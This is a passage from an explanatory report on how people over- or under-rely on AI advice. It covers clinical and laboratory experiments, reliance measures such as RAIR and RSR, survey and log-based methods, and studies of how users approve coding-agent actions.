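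The order therefore affects which error an experiment is likely to find, but this does not mean that answering first is always better. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial from the same year in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Physicians using the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either order.

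Experts follow fewer wrong suggestions, as the mammogram and aneurysm experiments found. Similarly, *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites work by Kücking and colleagues in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept incorrect recommendations. But experts also reject more good advice. Some of that is sensible, since a person who is usually right alone has less to gain by deferring, though not once the system is clearly better than the expert.

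The evidence on workload only partly fits the attention account. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), trained pathologists assessed tissue samples with and without AI, and with and without time pressure. They relied on the AI more under time pressure, but automation bias did not become more frequent. *What's the Difference?* describes another effect in pathology, "false confirmation", in which an AI makes the same mistake as a pathologist and so reinforces it. Time pressure weakened that effect, perhaps because hurried people pay less attention to the AI as well.

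*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. That can be reasonable when checking takes a lot of effort, but it is dangerous if AI errs most on the tasks that are hard to check.

Attitudes also have some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. This is some of the best evidence that a public with a less favourable view of AI would catch more errors. But warier people may also change suggestions that were right.

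### Why planted errors don't measure everyday harm

The rate at which people accept wrong answers covers only cases where the AI is wrong. Researchers plant many errors because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe enough. These errors made up 30% of the last 40 suggestions in the mammogram experiment and half of the recommendations in the Pakistani trial.

The table shows what the Pakistani result would imply for AI that errs less often, if a wrong recommendation always lowers the chance of a correct first-choice diagnosis by 29 points, from 90.5%. The last column is also based on physicians being right 80% of the time without AI, a figure chosen for illustration.

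| Share of AI recommendations that are wrong | Right diagnoses lost per 100 cases to AI errors | Net change per 100 cases compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the trial | 14.4 | −3.9 |
| 20% | 5.8 | +4.7 |
| 5% | 1.4 | +9.1 |
| 1% | 0.3 | +10.2 |

Physicians in all four rows are equally likely to follow the AI when it is wrong, but the AI's overall effect is harmful in the first row and beneficial in the other three.

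However, people may react differently to rare errors than to common ones. Physicians who often see bad advice may become suspicious, while those who have seen hundreds of good answers may stop checking. They would then be more likely to accept any given error in daily use than in the laboratory. If each error were twice as likely to mislead physicians using a system that errs 5% of the time, they would lose about 2.9 diagnoses per 100 cases instead of 1.4, which is still a fifth of the loss in the trial.

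Natural errors also fall on different cases from planted ones. A researcher can plant a mistake in a case that most physicians would get right, so those who follow it usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. Real systems tend to fail on hard cases, where the physician may be wrong anyway. In Chanda's experiment, physicians' first answers were wrong in 48% of the decisions where CORA was wrong, but in 27% of those where it was right. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, therefore separates agreeing with a wrong AI answer from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Only the second is clearly harm caused by the AI, although an AI that confirms a physician's mistake can also do harm by removing a doubt that might have led to a second look.

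A test set can also hide over-reliance if cancer is more common in it than in the clinic. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary screening. Suppose an AI detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If half the women have cancer, 90% of its flags are right, but if 1% do, only about 8% are. A radiologist who accepts most flags would be behaving sensibly in the test but relying far too much on the AI in the clinic.

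An experiment that plants no errors in the AI's output gives a more realistic idea of how often harm occurs. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. Of 5,264 readings with AI, 477 (9.1%) changed from a wrong diagnosis to a right one and 32 (0.6%) became less accurate. Twelve (0.2%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting wrong AI output. A very accurate AI would produce a low harm figure even if pathologists accepted all its output, so the 0.2% does not show that they were good at resisting errors.

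An error that a clinician accepts doesn't always harm the patient. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. If both figures refer to all the wrong readings, three in five of the accepted errors didn't lead to unnecessary drugs. Experiments that use written cases end with the diagnosis, so they can't show whether a later test or a colleague would have caught the mistake.

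Laboratory rates of under-reliance need similarly careful interpretation. The MRI study used scans that a radiologist had chosen as typical of challenging cases, and its AI was set to be wrong on one in five. Clinicians who notice such frequent errors have reason to keep their own answers. They might accept the AI's answer more often if it were wrong on one case in fifty.

### Which error is more likely where

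Over-reliance is the greater concern when people monitor an automated system while doing something else, because they have no answer of their own to compare with the system's and may not look at the evidence at all. The students in Skitka's study already underestimated their aid, so persuading them to trust it even less might not have given them the reason they needed to look at the gauges.

The better evidence now suggests that specialists who examine a case before seeing an AI's opinion rely on that opinion too little. Lower trust would probably do harm wherever the AI is more accurate than they are, as it was for the ECG readers and Chanda's dermatologists. Where the specialists and the AI are about equally accurate, as on the MRI scans, raising or lowering trust in general would make little difference. Those radiologists could gain much more by learning which kinds of scan the AI reads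 well.

Novices and non-specialists are easier for AI to mislead, but they also have more to gain from it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made a right decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support lowered accuracy below what people achieved alone. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. If so, someone with a 50% chance of being right would rise to about 91%. A trainee may therefore do better with a good AI than without one, even if she accepts nearly all of its errors, though she may learn less from the cases. With a poor AI, the same habit would make her less accurate.

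Trials disagree on whether physicians who use chatbots as an optional reference rely on them too much or too little. The physicians in Goh's trial gained little from a model that outperformed them, while the Pakistani physicians lost accuracy when half the advice was wrong. The difference in advice quality is large enough to explain both results, even if the two groups were equally trusting.

The balance between over-reliance and under-reliance is least certain for people who use chatbots at work and at home, the group that trust polls mostly describe. The labelling experiment shows that they let some errors through, and many employees in Gillespie's study admitted to using AI output without evaluating it. On the other side, when Steyvers's participants overrode a language model, they did slightly worse than the model did on the same questions. People usually don't write down their own answer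 before asking a chatbot, so ordinary use leaves no record of whether the chatbot corrected a mistake or introduced one. The balance probably also differs by task because the stakes differ.

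## How experiments measure appropriate reliance

Ordinary use doesn't record what a person would have answered without the AI. Researchers can get this record by having participants answer alone, then see the AI's answer and give a final one. This answer-first design comes from research on how people take advice from one another. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used it.

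The answer people give before they see the AI's advice shows whether the AI misled them or only repeated a mistake they had already made. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this difference matters ethically as well as for measurement.

In an invented example, User A and User B each answer the same 100 two-choice questions and give identical first answers.

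| First answer | AI's answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 |

Suppose users A and B each judge 100 cases with help from an AI. Each user alone is right in 70 cases, and the AI is right in 80. Each user agrees with the AI in 66 cases, 58 of them correctly, and keeps those answers. In the other 34, only the AI is right in 22 and only the user is right in 12. User A switches to the AI's answer in 11 of the 22 and 6 of the 12, and ends with 58 + 11 + 6 = 75 right answers. User B switches in 15 of the 22 and 2 of the 12, and ends with 58 + 15 + 10 = 83. Always following the AI would give 80 right answers, never following it 70, and choosing correctly in every disagreement 92.

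### How often people follow the AI

Some measures count only how often people follow the AI:

agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases

switch rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements

Users A and B each initially agree with the AI in 66 of 100 cases and switch to its answer in 17 of the 34 disagreements, so each ends up agreeing with it in 83 cases. Their agreement and switch rates are identical, although B is 8 percentage points more accurate.

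Weight of advice is a similar measure for numerical estimates:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |AI's estimate − first estimate|

If a person values a house at $200,000, the AI says $300,000 and the person settles on $240,000, the weight of advice is 40,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The best weight depends on the true value, so 0.4 is ideal if the house is worth $240,000 and too low if it is worth $300,000. When there are only two possible answers, the weight in each disagreement is 0 or 1, so its average is the switch rate. Only one of the 22 experiments reported weight of advice, and it was the only one that asked for numerical estimates.

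### Three ways to classify the same answers

To judge whether reliance is appropriate, researchers also have to consider whether the person and the AI were each right. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of doing this, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. Ten of the experiments took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

The traditional view compares the AI's answer with the person's final answer and ignores the first one:

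over-reliance = wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers

under-reliance = right AI answers rejected ÷ all right AI answers

User A accepts 14 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, so A's over-reliance is 70%. But in 8 of those 14 cases, A had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing the advice. The AI may have made A more confident in those mistakes, but it did not cause them.

The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced, leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses the same approach, explains that such cases can't show whether people relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Two measures cover the disagreements:

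relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to a right AI answer ÷ cases where only the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = refusals to switch to a wrong AI answer ÷ cases where only the person was right

A has an RAIR of 11 ÷ 22 = 0.50 and an RSR of 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50. B has an RAIR of 15 ÷ 22 = 0.68 and an RSR of 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83. By these measures, under-reliance is 1 − RAIR and over-reliance is 1 − RSR.

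The dominance view, from a 2023 paper by Cabitza and others, classifies every case by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or detrimental. Its labels can be confusing. For example, it calls a switch from a wrong answer to a right one "beneficial over-reliance", while most researchers use "over-reliance" only for mistakes.

| First answer | AI | Final answer | User A | User B | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
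|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 58 | 58 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 11 | 15 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 11 | 7 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | 10 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
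| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 2 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

A's over-reliance is 70% on the traditional view (14 of 20) and 50% on the appropriateness view (6 of 12). A formula in the review's appendix divides by all initial disagreements and gives 18% (6 of 34). Anyone comparing rates of over-reliance between experiments therefore needs to check what the researchers divided by.

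The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. On the traditional view, 14 of A's 25 errors come from accepting wrong advice and 11 from rejecting right advice, which suggests that A relies on the AI too much. But A would have got five more answers right by always following the AI, which suggests that A relies on it too little. Guo and colleagues point out the same contradiction in real experiments. People using the AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they follow it too little, yet most of the lost accuracy seems to come from accepting its mistakes.

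Researchers also measure over-reliance more often than under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments, 13 measured over-reliance as a separate quantity and 8 measured under-reliance that way, while 10 used RAIR and 9 used RSR. The most common measure, used in 16, was the accuracy of final decisions. Nearly all the experiments tested lay people, often on tasks outside their expertise, and about a third used a simulated AI, so it is uncertain whether the measures would give similar results for professionals doing their own work.

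### Reading RAIR and RSR together

A high RAIR or RSR means little by itself. Someone who never switches has a perfect RSR of 1 and an RAIR of 0, and someone who always switches has the reverse. People who switch at random in 30% of disagreements will have an RAIR of about 0.3 and an RSR of about 0.7. The two scores add up to about 1 at any switch rate unless people can tell good advice from bad. A's scores add up to exactly 1, so A did no better than someone switching at random. B's add up to 1.52. Chanda's dermatologists scored 0.64 and 0.65, which add up to 1.29.

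To try out their measures, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on only half of them. Half the participants also saw which words had most influenced the AI.

Participants who didn't see the words had an RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched about 30% of the time if it was right and about 28% if it was wrong, so they could hardly tell right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants kept their right answers mainly because they seldom changed any answer. Participants who saw the words were slightly better at telling the difference, with an RAIR of 0.39 and an RSR of 0.69.

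The experiment also measured trust with four questions at the end. Seeing the words had no detectable effect on trust, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the improvement. People who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, with coefficients of nearly the same size (0.06 and −0.05). This means they switched to the AI's answer more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

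Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if people do better with the AI than either they or the AI would do alone. When the AI is more accurate than the person, they pass this test if

RSR × cases where only the person was right > (1 − RAIR) × cases where only the AI was right.

A person passes the test if they avoid more AI errors than they reject right AI answers. A avoids 0.50 × 12 = 6 errors but rejects 0.50 × 22 = 11 right answers, so A fails. B passes by avoiding 10 errors and rejecting 7 right answers. The participants who judged hotel reviews also failed.

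The test gets harder to pass as the AI improves. Suppose a new version of the AI is right in 92 of 100 cases. It and B are both right in 66 cases, only B is right in 4, only the AI is right in 26, and both are wrong in 4. With the same RAIR and RSR as before, B would score about 87%. That is better than before but worse than the AI alone, so B would fail the test despite being no worse at judging advice.

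### Relying at the wrong rate or in the wrong cases

RAIR and RSR show how often people make each kind of mistake, but not whether people would gain more by changing how often they follow the AI or by choosing better when to follow it. Guo and colleagues separate these two possible gains by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information.

In the example, an ideal decision-maker who could tell who was right in every disagreement would score 92. If she could switch only 17 times, as A and B did, she would use every switch where only the AI was right. She would then score 58 + 17 + 12 = 87. These two scores split each user's shortfall into two parts:

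reliance loss = ideal score − ideal score at the user's own switch rate

discrimination loss = ideal score at the user's own switch rate − user's actual score

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss | 92 − 87 = 5 | 92 − 87 = 5 |
| Discrimination loss | 87 − 75 = 12 | 87 − 83 = 4 |
| Total shortfall | 17 | 9 |

Guo and colleagues make losses comparable across tasks by dividing each loss by the most an ideal decision-maker could gain over always following the AI or never following it, whichever is better. Here this maximum gain is 92 − 80 = 12, so A's losses become 0.42 and 1.00, and B's become 0.42 and 0.33.

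Both users follow the AI too rarely, since the ideal decision-maker would switch to its answer in 22 of the 34 disagreements, or 65%. But if A switched in 65% of disagreements and still chose which ones at random, A's accuracy would rise only from 75% to about 76.5%. A would gain much more from learning when the AI is likely to be right.

The ideal score depends on what information people have. Suppose users can tell only whether a question is routine or unusual. Of the 34 disagreements, 20 are on routine questions, where the AI is right 17 times, and 14 are on unusual ones, where it is right 5 times. Users do best by following the AI on routine questions and their own judgment on unusual ones. This gives 58 + 17 + 9 = 84, and they could not expect to reach 92 with only this information.

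Researchers usually can't know exactly how much the information in a case reveals, so Guo and colleagues estimate a range. They calculate the upper limit by assuming the right choice in every case can be known. They calculate the lower limit by grouping similar cases and using the choice that works best for each group, as with the routine and unusual questions.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school entrance test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve their scores, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their scores only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the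 wrong questions, so making participants generally more sceptical would hardly have helped.

In another of the experiments, Lai and Tan had people identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker could barely have improved on it. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI together can do better than either alone.

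The method assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, which often isn't true when they make numerical estimates. Discrimination loss also combines misjudging when the AI is right with misjudging when one is right oneself, and these two problems may need different remedies.

### Reliance and decision quality

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, study people who see the AI's answer along with the question and either adhere to it or override it. In that case,

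final accuracy = AI accuracy + right overrides − wrong overrides.

The formula also gives the scores for A and B, who each override the AI 17 times. A is right in 6 of those overrides and wrong in 11, so A scores 80 + 6 − 11 = 75. B is right in 10 and wrong in 7, so B scores 80 + 10 − 7 = 83. The score would have been 97 if all 17 overrides had been right and 63 if all had been wrong, so an agreement rate of 83% is compatible with anything from 63% to 97% accuracy. A and B could not have reached 97%, because they had already agreed with the AI on eight wrong answers.

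This AI makes only 20 mistakes. If someone overrides it in more than 40 cases, more than 20 of those overrides must be wrong, so that person can't do better than the AI alone.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest calling it over-reliance when people agree with the AI more often than it is right. A and B each agree with the AI in 83% of cases, and it is right in 80%, so both over-rely on it by this definition. Both under-rely on it by Guo and colleagues' definition. The results differ because the agreement rate includes the 66 cases where the user and the AI agreed from the start, which Guo and colleagues exclude.

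Accuracy alone can't show whether people have become better at using advice. Suppose two training courses each raise A's accuracy from 75% to 80%. The first teaches A to always follow the AI. After the second, A switches to the AI's answer in 14 of the 22 cases where only the AI is right and in 4 of the 12 where only A is right. If an update then makes the AI wrong on ten questions that A and the AI both got right before, A will make ten more mistakes after the first course but only three or four more after the second.

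Perfectly appropriate reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let them see immediately whether it is right. When it is wrong, they use their own judgement, which is right 80% of the time for Avery and 50% for Blake. Avery's accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake's is 55%, although both rely on the AI only when it is right.

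### What answering first changes

Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's advice may change the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure. Schemmer and colleagues note that people who have already worked through a question may be better prepared to spot bad advice, but may also cling to their first answer. This second effect could help explain why participants in their study so rarely changed their answers. Schoeffer and colleagues add that in many real decisions, nobody records their own answer before seeing the AI's.

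In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some people saw the AI's prediction along with the case, and others made their own prediction before seeing it. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, people who answered first followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Answer-first experiments may therefore make people's overall level of reliance look better than it is in ordinary use.

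Researchers can instead have some people do the task without AI and use their answers to estimate what others would have said unaided. Schemmer and colleagues suggest building a statistical model to make this estimate, but they warn that it would also only approximate real behaviour.

### When the outcome is a poor standard

RAIR and RSR can count sound choices as mistakes because, as Fok and Weld object, people can choose well and still be unlucky. In the example with routine and unusual questions, the best available policy gives an RAIR of 17 ÷ 22 = 0.77 and an RSR of 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. An experimenter would still count five cases of under-reliance and three of over-reliance.

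One reply is that outcomes are still useful for comparing groups. If two groups see the same cases and have the same information, bad luck should affect both about equally, so a difference between them will mostly reflect how they used the advice. Guo and colleagues' method can also account for limited information by using 84 rather than 92 as the ideal score. Still, an RAIR or RSR below 1 doesn't by itself prove poor judgement.

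Researchers may also be wrong about the right answer. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, point out that AI systems used in real decisions usually predict a recorded outcome, which may not be what the decision-maker cares about. For example, some systems rate young defendants as high-risk because young people are more often re-arrested. Judges sometimes release them anyway, partly because they consider young people less culpable. If a released defendant is re-arrested, a researcher who treats re-arrest as the right answer will say that the judge under-relied on the AI.

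Earlier decisions can distort the records too. If a social worker investigates a family and prevents abuse, the records will show no harm, and an AI trained on them may learn that similar families are safe. If a social worker then ignores the AI's low-risk rating and investigates such a family, they may be right but look under-reliant. Lending records show repayment only for applicants who received loans, so researchers can't tell whether a rejected applicant would have defaulted.

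A few mislabelled cases can change the verdict on a user. Suppose the record was wrong in 4 of the 11 cases where User A rejected supposedly right advice, and A was actually right. A's accuracy with the AI then rises from 75% to 79%, while the AI's own accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. A's RAIR rises to 11 ÷ 18 = 0.61 and A's RSR to 10 ÷ 16 = 0.63. A now does better with the AI than either would alone, so A passes Schemmer and colleagues' test.

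Laboratory researchers can reduce the problem by choosing questions with known answers, but their results may not apply to decisions where the right answer is disputed. For real decisions, Guerdan and colleagues recommend finding out whether people override an AI because they doubt its prediction or because they think it predicts the wrong thing. They also suggest checking the recorded outcome against other measures of what matters. Otherwise, an organisation might respond to apparent under-reliance by pressing staff to follow a badly designed tool.

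### Text that people accept in part

These measures are hardest to apply to chatbots. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have developed them mostly for tasks with a fixed right answer, where people either accept or reject the AI's advice. Much of what chatbots write has no single right version, and people often keep some of it and change the rest.

A researcher can divide a text into separate claims and score each one. Suppose a chatbot drafts a briefing with 20 factual claims, of which 17 are right and 3 are wrong. The user keeps 16 of the right claims and 2 of the wrong ones. On the traditional view, the user over-relied on 2 of the 3 wrong claims and under-relied on 1 of the 17 right ones. But the researcher can't calculate RAIR or RSR, because the user had no earlier answer to compare with each claim. Counting claims also gives a misspelled name the same weight as a wrong drug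 dose, and it misses any important fact the chatbot left out.

Researchers could address some of these problems by weighting errors by the harm they would do and asking users a few key questions before showing them the draft. They could also randomly assign people to write with or without a chatbot and compare the finished documents. That would show whether the chatbot helped overall, but not whether users kept the right parts of what it wrote. Raees and Papangelis add that the same text may be more useful to some groups of users than to others, so a user who rejects a passage that an expert would keep isn't necessarily wrong.

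## How to measure reliance among the public

To calculate RAIR or RSR, researchers need to know which answers are right and what each person would have answered without AI. Daily use seldom shows either, but researchers can study the traces people leave when they use AI, and they can build small tests with known answers into a survey.

### What conversation records show

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The answers came from 98,007 conversations in ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations gathered with users' consent.

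A language model sorted the users' replies. A reply counted as checking if the user asked for a source, an explanation or confirmation ("Are you sure?") without offering another answer. It counted as challenging if the user disputed the answer or proposed a correction, and as accepting if the user carried on. About a quarter of the pairs were excluded because the answer contained nothing to check or the reply didn't engage with it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers in the remaining 368,644 pairs.

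The wording of an answer was only modestly related to whether users questioned it. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher. After partial refusals, users made 83% more checks and about twice as many challenges per acceptance. The conversation's subject, purpose and length so far predicted the user's next reply slightly better than the answer's features did (AUCs of 0.59 and 0.55), but neither predicted it well.

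Scrutiny was also concentrated in some conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five usable exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of answers. About 14% of conversations about technical help fell into that group, against 5% of those about writing, perhaps because faulty code soon stops working.

These records leave out any check made outside the chat. They also leave out the last answer in every conversation, since no reply follows it, and that may be the answer the user acted on. The records don't show who was right either, so a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer adds as much to the scrutiny rate as one who catches an error.

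Surveys suggest that checks outside the chat are common. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly, and 94.7% said they verified answers sometimes but not always. Looking for more information online was among the most common methods, and asking the chatbot how confident it was in its answer was among the least common. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) asked AI users in a sample of 1,503 Americans an open question about checking. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% described checking at least sometimes.

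But self-reports of checking depend on the question, much as stated trust does. Both surveys took place in May 2025, yet 13% of people in Kelley's said they always check, compared with 1.4% in Warren's. Kelley and colleagues let people describe their habits in their own words. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, which makes it harder to claim to always check.

Surveys can also ask whether relying on AI has caused harm, but people can report only the mistakes they discovered, so the most careless users may report the fewest. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, surveyed 500 American users of language models in January 2025, and 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on a model's information.

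### Signs of over-reliance in what people do

Clicks and keystrokes give a more detailed record than messages. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged them for 77 people from two universities who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's output. They measured over-reliance by how many of these errors remained in the finished summary or itinerary, and by how much worse people ranked the equipment with the chatbot than without it.

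Five behaviours were associated with high or low over-reliance. In the trip task, people who over-relied pasted text five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time, and didn't edit it. Those who relied less pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text. In the ranking task, people who over-relied went back to the chatbot for each item, and some hesitated before asking it but still adopted its answer. Careful users read the task before consulting the chatbot and made small edits to particular passages of the summary.

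A company could look for the same patterns in its own logs, but it would learn only that people weren't checking the answers, not whether their reliance was warranted. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user who pastes its answers unread is usually pasting correct text. The patterns also may not carry over to other work, because four of the five appeared in only one of the three tasks, and one was based on seven people.

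### Coding agents that act without approval

Coding agents leave a clearer record, because users decide whether an agent may act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on the company's own agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble.

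That may be right, but the rise could also occur without anyone changing their behavior. Suppose 1,000 people start using the agent, and 200 of them skip approvals from the first day. If 60% of those 200 are still using it after 750 sessions, and 22.5% of the other 800 are, 120 of the 300 people left skip approvals. The rate has doubled from 20% to 40% only because cautious users were more likely to leave. Following the same people over time would show whether their behavior changed. Settings also play a part, since Claude Code then asked for approval by default and some people may have taken a while to turn that off.

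A later test examined how well people review the actions they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. In a separate study, 1,053 paid testers each received one request that the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

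Refusing 3% of requests at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones, so the testers did only slightly better than chance. They weren't protecting their own code, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a reason to make manual approval look bad, because it was promoting an automatic check to replace it. That check became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, so a rise in unapproved actions after that date is weak evidence of greater trust.

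### Telling warranted from careless

A fall in checking looks the same in a log whether or not it is justified. One user may stop checking because her agent has become so accurate that it is no longer worth the effort, and another may stop because he is bored. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know how accurate each agent is on that kind of task, how much harm an error would do, and whether the user has switched to another kind of check, such as automated tests.

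Researchers can get the accuracy figure from a random audit. Suppose experts examine a random sample of 1,000 outputs that users accepted unchecked. If 20 are wrong, users lose an average of $2 per output by not checking, which is less than the price of a check. If 60 are wrong, they lose $6 and should have checked. The margin of error on the 2% figure is just under one percentage point, so the audit is large enough to distinguish the two cases. It still wouldn't show whether reliance was warranted, because that depends on what users could have known beforehand. To establish that, researchers would also have to look at users' past results with the tool and any test scores they had seen.

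Data on outcomes also help show whether reliance is warranted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about 5 for a novice. Novices reached verified success, which required evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate skill or above. People who delegated more per instruction therefore tended to get better results, which we wouldn't expect if they were merely careless. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a user who writes precise instructions may be rated highly on both. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later threw the code away.

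### Asking for a number

A poll can come closer to measuring calibration by asking people for an estimate that has a right answer. For example, it could ask, "If you asked the free version of ChatGPT 100 questions like this one about mixing medicines, how many would it answer correctly?" The pollster would then put a large set of such questions to that system and compare its score with people's estimates.

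Kelley and colleagues asked how often generative AI makes mistakes, and 70% of respondents answered "sometimes", "often" or "very often". No test could show whether they were right, because "sometimes" might mean one answer in five or one in five hundred. When the researchers asked what else people wanted to know about AI's mistakes, one respondent wrote, "What % of errors are found?"

Experimenters have asked people to estimate an AI's accuracy as a number. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged whether people in pictures were under or over 21 with an AI assistant's help. After 160 rounds, they used a slider from 0% to 100% to say how often the assistant had been right. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) compared people's estimates with the true accuracy of AI advisers in a lie-detection task. On average, people overestimated the low- and medium-quality advisers.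 Their estimates changed little if the researchers paid them for accurate estimates or asked before they had seen any advice, which suggests that a simple question, without payment for accuracy, may be good enough for a poll.

The average estimate can mislead, though. If a system is 80% accurate, and half the public say 95% and half say 65%, the average is right but everyone is off by 15 points. If checking is worthwhile whenever accuracy is below 85%, the half who said 65% will check, as they should, but the half who said 95% won't. Pollsters should therefore report the average estimate, the average size of the errors, and the share of people whose estimates fall on the wrong side of the threshold for checking.

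The question also has to describe a particular task. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) models how people generalise from one answer to another. Seeing a language model fail a basic question tends to change what people expect of it on a hard one, but seeing it succeed hardly does, so an estimate for "questions in general" may reflect one memorable mistake. Even an accurate estimate for each task would measure only calibration. To measure discrimination, researchers have to ask about individual answers, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

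### Putting real answers in a survey

Some large surveys already show people AI answers. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 American AI users each saw one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. They rated its accuracy and how much they would trust the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was correct and rated their trust again. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) had 4,927 people, matched to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, rate nine of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results and say whether they would share them. Both studies recorded opinions of the answers, but to measure reliance, a survey would have to record what people did with them.

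A survey could open with the usual poll question on trust, then give each respondent ten questions with known answers, each shown with a real AI answer. The respondent can accept the AI's answer, reject it or press a button to look the matter up. Correct answers earn a small payment, which gives respondents a reason to check despite the time it takes. Some respondents should answer each question before seeing the AI's answer, so that researchers can calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Others should see the AI's answer from the start, because answering first can change how people use advice.

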